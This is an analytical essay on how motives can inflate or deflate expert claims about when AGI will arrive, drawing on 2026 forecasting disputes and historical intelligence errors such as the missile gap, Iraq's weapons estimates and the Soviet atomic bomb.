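# Detecting motivated exaggeration and understatement in expert claims about AI timelines

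## What a timeline claim is and how a motive can bend it

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Governments and investors plan around these estimates, and experts' estimates differ by decades. Many experts also gain or lose depending on what the public believes. A company that sells AI may profit if investors think AGI is close, and may also profit if regulators think it is far off. A safety organisation raises money more easily when danger seems near, and a critic known for doubting AI has a reputation to protect.

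By late 2026 AI capability was rising fast, and people in the debate were openly accusing one another of bad faith. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the technology they build, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact on human control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" and proposed legislation to slow its development. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. He had already suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The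 technology critic Marx (2026), whose politics differ from Sacks's, argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) replied that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) made the reverse accusation, tracing much of the campaign against the warnings to industry insiders and political groups.

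### One belief, several dates

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a careful timeline gives a probability for each date. It also has to define the event. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, have read the same evidence and agree on every figure below (the numbers are invented).

| By the end of | AI as good as top experts exists in some laboratory | AI has taken over half of today's remote jobs |
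|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 5% |
| 2031 | 50% | 20% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 75% |

Ana and Ben agree about everything, but the dates they give newspapers are ten years apart. Ana says AGI could arrive by 2028, which is her 25% point for the laboratory event. Ben says 2038 is a better guess, which is his 50% point, or median, for the jobs event. If Ben had also been thinking of the laboratory event, he would have said 2031, and their dates would still have differed by three years because they quoted different percentiles.

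Real forecasts differ in the same ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Wording matters even when the question seems to stay the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

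In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. A journalist could accurately quote any of these years from the same forecast. Ord suspects that much of the public dispute has this form, with people who worry about AI and people who sell it talking about the early years because so much would follow if AGI came then, and more conservative people talking about the later years because those are more likely.

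Averages can also mislead, because the mean and median of the same forecasts can be decades apart. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI able to do most human professions. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the mean answer to the 50% question was 2081 because a minority named very distant years. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a 2026 forum post, points out that an individual forecaster's mean date is undefined if they see any chance that AGI never arrives.

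Several newspapers made a version of this mistake in January 2026. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had published a scenario called *AI 2027*, named for a year close to the one its authors then thought most likely for AGI. When the group released a new forecasting model, the newspapers reported that the experts had delayed their predictions. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had compared an old most-likely year with a new figure closer to a median. The objection is sound, but Kokotajlo's forecast had also moved later, from a median of 2028 for AGI in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

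A forecast can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. Since August 2026, the same group's estimates, given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. An official who expects a slowdown could accept every number in the update and still predict a later year.

Matching the event, the percentile and the condition removes some disagreement, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. Motive is one possible explanation for the remaining disagreement.

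### Inflation, deflation and five sources of a slanted estimate

Inflation means making a danger or capability look nearer or larger than disinterested analysis would support, and deflation means making it look more distant or smaller. The idea of inflation comes from the study of national security. The political scientists Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify", and timeline claims are mostly about urgency.

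A claim is exaggerated or understated relative to what the evidence supported when it was made, so an inflated claim may still come true, and a sober one may prove wrong. A firm might also exaggerate what its product can do while playing down the harm it could cause. Some listeners hear an early date for AGI as a warning and others as a promise, whereas an enemy's missile strength is only bad news. This is why Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, can read talk of extinction as advertising.

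Thrall and Cramer's word "effort" implies intent. Benjamin Friedman uses a looser definition, under which inflation "need not involve lying", in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long argued for a less interventionist US foreign policy. His example is a person who warns skiers on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling them true stories of deaths in the Canadian Rockies, but leaves out how likely an avalanche is on their slope. The looser definition suits AI timelines better, because a slanted estimate can come from at least five sources, and only one requires the speaker to say something they don't believe.

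A timeline claim can be wrong without any motive behind it. In July 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected mistakes in its model. Honest errors do not always cancel out. Sarma and colleagues describe an older finding, from a small dataset, that forecasters tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they are writing in. A shared habit like that would bias forecasts in one direction even if nobody intended it.

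A group can share a view because of who joins or stays, which is called a selection effect. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job preparing for it, so an organisation full of them will report short timelines even if every member is honest and careful. In 2021 Lifland, whose own median was then 2060, discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety as "selected for short timelines". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Selection could explain the gap, but it is modest, and the conference-goers may simply have thought harder about the question. Selection can also push the other way. When METR, which evaluates AI models, measured how much AI speeds up programmers, it judged its own result too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take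 part.

Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. Timeline models leave plenty of room for it because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly AI's contribution to programming is growing. A forecaster can choose a defensible value for each quantity while leaning slightly in the same direction every time. These small biases add up, even though no single choice looks wrong. In their August update, Kokotajlo's group concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried to guard against this by setting their inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified model first. The wish to be proved right or to agree with colleagues can bias a forecaster as much as money can.

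Deliberate misreporting means stating an estimate that differs from what one believes. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone with a stake in AI companies could also mislead people without speaking, by trading in a prediction market with few bettors to move the price that others quote as the crowd's forecast. Selective emphasis is a borderline case. A speaker who gives only the year by which they put the chance at 10%, knowing that the audience will hear it as the expected year, has misled people without saying anything false. Friedman thinks that scholars blame misperception too readily and dishonesty too rarely, partly because dishonesty is hidden and partly because misperception is a problem that their own expertise could correct. This is a fair warning against excessive charity, but it doesn't make dishonesty easier to prove.

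Finally, a person may warn early because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare, even though the volcano probably won't erupt. Ord recommends that governments likewise give early AGI somewhat more weight in their planning than its probability alone would justify. This is sound as long as the caution affects the plans and not the stated probability. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 can fairly say that 10% is enough to prepare for, but exaggerates by saying "AGI is coming in 2028". Friedman admits that prudent warning and exaggeration are hard to tell apart, especially when warning is the speaker's job.

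Several of these sources can act on one person. An employee of an AI company may have joined because they expected AGI soon, may own shares that gain value when people expect it, and may think the public deserves early notice. Each of these could lead the employee to make the same claim, so observers need signs of bias that they can find in the claim itself, without knowing what the speaker was thinking.

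### Four marks of inflation and their mirror images

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a political science study of the US government's case for invading Iraq, proposes four such signs. Any one of them distinguishes threat inflation from what Kaufmann calls "ordinary conservatism", the normal caution of people who assess threats. Kaufmann wrote only about exaggeration, so the right-hand column below reverses each sign to detect understatement.

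| Kaufmann's mark of inflation | Mirror image for deflation |
|---|---|
| Claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible | Reassurances rule out what disinterested experts consider plausible |
| The speaker asserts the worst case on one factual question after another, though the questions have little to do with each other | The speaker asserts the most reassuring case on each of them |
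| The speaker holds evidence to a double standard that favours the worst case | The speaker accepts reassuring evidence easily and demands proof of anything alarming |
| The argument is circular: hostile intentions prove the weapons, and the weapons prove the intentions | "AI cannot reason, so this result must be a trick; the results are all tricks, so AI cannot reason" |

The first mark is harder to apply to AI than to weapons because the plausible range is so wide. Ord's own 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years. Counted from 2026, when Ord was writing, that range includes a claim that AGI might come in 2030 and a claim that it might take until 2080, but it doesn't support great confidence in either. By this standard, Amodei's statement of February 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030" deserves more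 scrutiny than the researcher Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Even Kokotajlo, who is not a skeptic, puts only about even odds on expert-level AI by 2030. These forecasts concern somewhat different events, so comparing them raises a question about Amodei's confidence but doesn't settle it. Disinterested experts are also hard to find, because so many of the people who know the technology work for its makers. Kaufmann cites a related test from the political scientist Jack Snyder, which is whether the assertion would remain credible under rigorous, disinterested and public evaluation. This eases the difficulty a little, because the test depends less on who the judges are and more on how they proceed.

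Kaufmann thinks disinterested analysis is unlikely to produce a run of worst cases, since unrelated uncertainties should not all resolve in the same direction. For AI, "worst case" should become "earliest" or "latest", because some people see early arrival as good news. The questions also have to be truly separate. Someone who believes that AI will soon automate AI research has a consistent reason to expect early dates for robots, drug discovery and much else, so those early dates reflect one belief. It would be more telling if that person also took the most dramatic view of matters the belief doesn't affect, such as how persuasive today's chatbots are. Similarly, a skeptic who holds that AI is useless to programmers, that its customers will soon leave and that the supply of chips is about to fail has made three separate judgments that all lean the same way.

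Double standards are the easiest sign of bias to check, because anyone can compare how a speaker treats two pieces of evidence on the same point. For example, in an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI speeds up programmers by a factor of about four, while METR's study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. Someone exaggerating progress would quote the survey and dismiss the study for its selection problem, while someone understating it would quote the study and dismiss the survey as company enthusiasm. Both objections are reasonable, but raising only one is the sign of bias. Kokotajlo raised both and settled on a factor of two.

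Circular reasoning about AI timelines often involves investment. Sarma and colleagues count heavy investment as real evidence about timelines, since investors lose money if they are wrong. That holds as long as the investors have independent reasons for investing. If they invested because forecasters said that AGI was near, the forecasters add no new evidence by citing the investment. Accusations of bad faith can also be circular, as when a critic rejects a forecast because the forecaster has an interest in it, then cites the rejected forecast as proof that the interest has distorted the forecaster's judgement.

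## Dangers overstated: the missile gap and Iraq's weapons

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against its actual arrival date. Estimates of an enemy's weapons are easier to judge, because someone has often counted the weapons since, and governments have released the secret papers in which analysts argued about them. Two American overestimates are unusually well documented. In late 1957, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range nuclear missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four launchers ready by then. In 2002, they reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but invading troops found no stockpiles.

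### A date that kept receding

The "missile gap" was a belief that the Soviet Union was acquiring intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. American nuclear forces relied on bombers at a limited number of unprotected bases, so a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most of them in one surprise attack. Soviet engineers tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. US intelligence agencies then forecast the size of the Soviet force in a series of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), joint written judgements that record dissents. Bird and Bird trace most of the changing forecasts in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents. Others appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that the analyst Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968.

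| Date of the estimate | Forecast of the Soviet force |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 in a crash programme |
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961, 350–450 by mid-1963 |
| August 1960 (CIA's figure, as the agencies disagreed) | 150 launchers by mid-1961, 400 by mid-1963 |
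| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers by mid-1961, 150–300 by mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in place |
| Later count | 4 launchers in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

An attentive reader could have seen before the deadline that this timeline was failing. In December 1957 the agencies thought a force of 500 missiles could be two and a half to three and a half years away. In February 1960 they put it at mid-1963 or later, still more than three years away. Stoertz records that the estimators intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments", so each estimate stayed fairly close to the one before it.

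The agencies had also begun to count launchers as well as missiles, and to forecast what the Soviets would probably build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed its method. The new method was better, but the switch made an honest revision look like manipulation, much as a change of measure confused newspaper reports about *AI 2027*.

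The figure of 500 had appeared earlier, in estimates of Soviet bombers. In 1955 American attachés counted 28 new heavy bombers at a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They also guessed the factory's floor space and working hours, and calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit their presumed targets. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500. A CIA team under Edward Proctor then noticed that the planes' tail numbers ran in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so output was about half what it thought.

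The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after Sputnik. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose history Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. If Kaplan is right, the estimate came from a belief about Soviet aims, and Air Force Intelligence kept it after the evidence that had first supported it no longer held. President Eisenhower had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap. When he learned how many of its assumptions had failed, he felt safer in resisting the alarm about missiles.

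### Rivals with opposite interests

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so sharply that they put separate forecasts into the same NIE. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each agency had expected for mid-1961. The right-hand column adds what each stood to gain or lose.

| Agency | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Effect of a large Soviet force on its own budget |
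|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | Harmful, because more money would go to the Air Force |
| CIA | 150 | Little direct effect, because it bought no bombers or missiles |
| Air Force | 200 | Helpful, because it would justify more American bombers and missiles |

The estimates rise in exactly the order we would expect from the services' budget interests. But the Air Force's figure was only four times the Army's and Navy's, which was itself more than twelve times the true number. Budget interests may explain why the services differed, but not why the Army and Navy, which had good reason to estimate low, were still so far too high. All the agencies believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike, and that shared belief distorted the estimates more than the rivalry did.

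Suspicion of motives also misled people. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because the Army and Navy so obviously benefited from them. The head of naval intelligence also had a poor record, having refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Both were fair reasons to doubt the low figures, which were nonetheless the most accurate estimate available.

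The CIA's position was more complicated than the table shows. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion, Kaplan said that the analysts who found no gap had no vested interest in that conclusion, "quite the contrary", and that they were at first afraid to give a very low estimate. A dozen missiles could not support a first strike, so such a figure would have cast doubt on everything they believed about Soviet aims. A passage in the briefing notes fits this account, though ordinary caution could also explain its wording. In May 1961 the CIA put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 but conceded that "a rigid interpretation of the evidence" could give fewer than 50.

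Slanted figures also reached analysts who had no part in slanting them. Strategists at RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving National Intelligence Estimates after 1958 and got their Soviet figures from the Air Force. They checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies expected 50. Their method was sound, but their reliance on Air Force figures made the range they tested too narrow.

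Accounts of the true number of launchers differ because they rely on different evidence. In September 1961 the agencies estimated 10 to 25, which Stoertz notes they later lowered. The figure of four comes from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, as saying that the 1961 NIE gave exactly four. The declassified text of the September estimate gives 10 to 25, so Ellsberg seems to have attributed the later figure to the earlier document.

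### Were the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous"?

That phrase comes from the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap*, an introduction to its declassified papers. Part of the defence is sound. American analysts had studied Soviet test flights closely enough to describe the missile fairly well, but they knew much less about how many the Soviets were building. For most of the 1950s the CIA had no spies inside the missile programme, and the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country. The missile performed well in tests and Soviet factories could have made hundreds, but Stoertz reports that the analysts only later concluded that Soviet leaders had chosen, some time in 1958, to deploy just a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed better ones.

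The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library audience that Khrushchev exaggerated because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. Khrushchev and the US Air Force both benefited, for different reasons, when Americans believed in a large Soviet force. Advances in AI are also relatively easy for a rival to fake, the AI expert Missy Cummings has warned, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

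The defence is weaker on the numbers. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, wrote in an unpublished note that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out. Weak evidence about a serious threat is a good reason to publish a very wide range. But a year earlier the agencies had forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, and even the bottom of that range was 35 times the true number. Stoertz himself concluded that the NIEs had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects.

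The absence of signs that analysts expected to see was also evidence against a large force. A panel of outside experts predicted 20 to 30 Soviet tests between late 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an analyst's memoir, describes a joint group that reviewed the Air Force's evidence and reported in April 1960 that the only working launch site was the test range.

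In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that the Soviets must have carried out far more than the six ICBM tests the agency had detected. In his experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six tests could not lead to the hundreds of missiles forecast within a few years. His reasoning was good, but the mismatch could equally have meant that the forecast was too high. Lanphier wrongly concluded that the test count was too low, a conclusion that would help his company win a large contract.

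The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that in June of that year the agencies still drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. The Army and Navy estimated "a few" launchers, arguing that a substantial programme would have been detected. The Air Force estimated at least 120 because it believed Soviet secrecy had hidden the programme. It added that if some suspected sites turned out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", and it treated the secrecy itself as a sign of how much the Soviets valued their growing force. No search could have lowered an estimate built this way, and the reasoning is close to the circular argument in Kaufmann's list of marks.

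The State Department took a third position. Its intelligence director wanted the NIE to give both the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200, and the probable range of 75 to 125. His numbers were too high, but he kept the worst case separate from the forecast and labelled it as less likely, so readers could prepare for a force of 200 without expecting one.

Most people changed their minds when they received evidence that could have supported either side. From August 1960 Corona satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had, so a failure to find missiles became evidence that there were few. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the intelligence agencies had photographs of launch complexes under construction and could see how few there were. The Air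 Force still dissented, with a higher estimate. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, did not think its officers had lied. On a secret White House recording he blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", which describes motivated reasoning better than deliberate misreporting.

### Iraq: one estimate, two versions

The missile gap came mostly from the estimates themselves. In the Iraq case, officials also altered an estimate before releasing it to the public. In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for war, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies finished it in weeks, though such estimates commonly take months. In the classified version, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also admitted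 serious gaps in their knowledge. The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report* quotes them as writing that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes.

That October the CIA also released an unclassified public white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two versions. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* listed differences from that comparison, including those below.

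| Subject | Classified NIE | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed production | Iraq has resumed production |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred" tons |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, with a dissent from the Air Force's intelligence director | The dissent is missing |
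| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers or agents | The same list, with the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for purely stylistic reasons, because the white paper would speak for the whole government. The CIA's director and the official in charge of the NIE could not say who had added the words about the homeland. Style might explain any one of these edits, but stylistic edits should weaken claims about as often as they strengthen them. The committee's vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", which is slightly too strong, because the white paper was vaguer about which chemical agents Iraq was making and dropped the upper figure of 500 tons. But on the points that mattered most, every change made Iraq look more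 dangerous or the agencies look more certain.

Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, found a draft of the white paper from July 2002, two months before senators asked for the NIE. Officials later merged that draft with declassified parts of the NIE, so the white paper was not really a summary of the NIE. This makes it less likely that somebody went through the NIE deleting every doubt. It also means people began writing the public case before the agencies had finished weighing the evidence.

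Kaufmann finds all four marks of inflation in the administration's argument for war. On plausibility, officials described Saddam Hussein as a madman whom no threat of retaliation could deter. Yet in 2000 Condoleezza Rice, soon to be national security adviser, wrote that any such Iraqi weapons would be "unusable" because using them would bring "national obliteration". The intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked. Officials also took the most alarming view on four largely separate questions: whether anyone could deter Hussein, whether he was working with al-Qaeda, how close he was to a nuclear weapon, and what his chemical and biological weapons could do.

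The treatment of dissent is the best evidence of a double standard. Officials told the public that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, they played down the State and Energy Departments' view that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed official who later defended the administration's case to a reporter by saying "We were not lying" and that it was "just a matter of emphasis".

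### What the president read in private

Kaufmann blames the errors on officials who picked the intelligence they wanted, not on mistakes by the agencies. In 2005, however, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. Political pressure might explain some of this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

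The political scientist Robert Jervis at first had the same suspicion but gave it up. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had reached similar conclusions, and that the American agencies most exposed to political pressure were among the dissenters. This is strong evidence that much of the error was sincere. Analysts presumed so firmly that Iraq had active programmes that they did not use the formal procedures for challenging their assumptions. As with the missile gap, people with opposite interests made the same mistake, and interested parties then exaggerated the threat further.

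The WMD Commission also examined the short daily intelligence briefing that the president and few others saw. The White House had refused the Senate committee's request for the relevant briefings, but the commission was able to read articles from them on Iraq's weapons. It found the same faults as in other intelligence reports, "only in a magnified manner". The briefings often gave no hint of uncertainty, and they included information from a known fabricator. They also repeated the same material day after day, which, UPI (2005) reported, gave an impression of "many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources. These findings count against the assumption that leaders know a sober truth in private and tell the public a frightening story.

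The White House (2005) cited the finding to defend itself against suggestions that the president had seen better intelligence than Congress. The finding makes it more plausible that the president believed what he said, but it does not excuse the edits to the white paper or the silence about dissents, which other officials knew about. It also shows a weakness in testing for dishonesty by comparing what people say in public with what they hear in private. If the private information is itself distorted, the two will match even though the public claim is inflated.

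Scholars also disagree about why the inflated claims succeeded. Kaufmann thinks the "marketplace of ideas", the open debate that is supposed to expose bad arguments, failed largely because a president controls intelligence and has special authority on foreign policy. *Selling the Market Short* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offers competing explanations of the part open debate played before the war. The four marks apply whichever explanation is right, because they describe the claims rather than the public's response to them.

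### What people could see at the time

Many of the signs that now look obvious were in secret papers, so the public, officials with access and later historians had different chances of spotting them.

| | Public at the time | Officials with access | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Which services, companies and politicians stood to gain | The reused figure of 500, the receding date, the dissents, the failure to find launch sites | The count of four launchers, the Soviet decision to build few |
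| Iraq | Earlier official statements that Iraq could be contained, press reports that analysts thought an unprovoked attack unlikely | The missing caveats and dissents, the small number of sources | The absence of stockpiles, the tone of the president's briefings |

In 1960 the public could see the motives on both sides far more clearly than the evidence. Democrats campaigning for office, the Air Force and missile makers all benefited from talk of a missile gap, while Eisenhower's administration benefited from denying it. A voter who judged only by motive would have had no way to choose between the two sides. The administration's denials were correct, but Eisenhower could not explain his confidence without revealing the secret U-2 flights.

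The public had more information in 2002. Anyone could compare Rice's earlier article with the administration's new claims and ask what had been learned about Iraq in between. The attacks of September 2001 were a reason to tolerate less risk, but they were not new evidence about what Hussein had or wanted. On 9 October 2002 the Washington Post also reported that intelligence analysts doubted he would attack first. Comparing the administration's claims with these sources would have shown that its claims about how Hussein would use such weapons went beyond the evidence, though not that he had none.

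The fear of a German atomic bomb during the Second World War was mistaken but showed none of these signs. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had all left Europe to escape fascism, supported an American bomb project mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after advisers said a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The scientists overestimated the danger, but they did not exaggerate what their evidence suggested. They had no company or military budget to protect, they knew little about the German programme, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. The Bulletin's article, which is a warning against false arms races, still concludes that the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942.

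## Dangers understated: the Soviet bomb, Vietnam and the missile build-up

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb overestimated Germany's progress, but within a few years most American experts were underestimating the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date US intelligence thought most likely. In 1967 American commanders in Vietnam put the enemy's strength at under 300,000, while CIA analysts believed it was closer to 500,000. In the 1960s the intelligence agencies also expected the Soviets to build far fewer missiles than they did. All three errors were reassuring, but only in the Vietnam case is there strong evidence that people kept the figure low because of what they stood to lose.

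### A bomb four years early

After Hiroshima, American officials had to guess how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the guesses of generals, scientists and politicians, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official estimates. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and all three scientists in the table had worked on it.

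| Forecast made | By | Expected arrival of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | About 10 years, so 1955 |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5–20 years, depending on effort and secrecy |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | 6 years, so 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years, so 1951 |
| October 1946 | Official estimate | 1950–53 |
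| December 1947 | Official estimate | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Official estimate | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Official estimate | The same |

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else in the table and made the worst forecasts. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a later bomb. Groves knew, unlike most outsiders, that an Allied trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. That was a good reason to expect delay, but few people had ever searched for uranium, and it turned out to be plentiful. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, whereas many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them capable. Gordin compares these forecasts with today's guesses about AGI and points out that companies now hold the secrets.

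The physicists came closer partly by luck. The obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and ruined factories, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

Official forecasts of the Soviet bomb became less accurate as analysts studied the question. They began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and moved towards the later end while Soviet scientists were getting closer to a bomb. In the missile gap, a receding date was a sign that analysts had overstated the danger, but here they were understating it. A receding date shows that forecasters know little, but we need other evidence to tell whether they are overstating or understating the danger. Gordin suggests that people kept saying "five years" because few of them specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile,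 or when the five years had started.

Self-interest may have shaped some of the forecasts. The new Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, perhaps fearing that it would become obsolete, expected one late. But the physicists and engineers who worked on the official estimates had no obvious reason to want a late date. The way they handled one piece of evidence looks more like habit than self-interest.

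In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced only three to five tons of such calcium a year. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they believed that the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them. They concluded that the programme was going badly and had produced, at best, a small pilot reactor.

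The analysts' figure for Soviet uranium ore came from prewar geological surveys, and by then the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals. The analysts had conflicting evidence about the supply and relied on the older evidence. A year later they accepted that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the text of the July 1948 estimate, shows that they raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make but still expected the first one in mid-1953. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained in the natural sciences trusted geological data more than reports from spies. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

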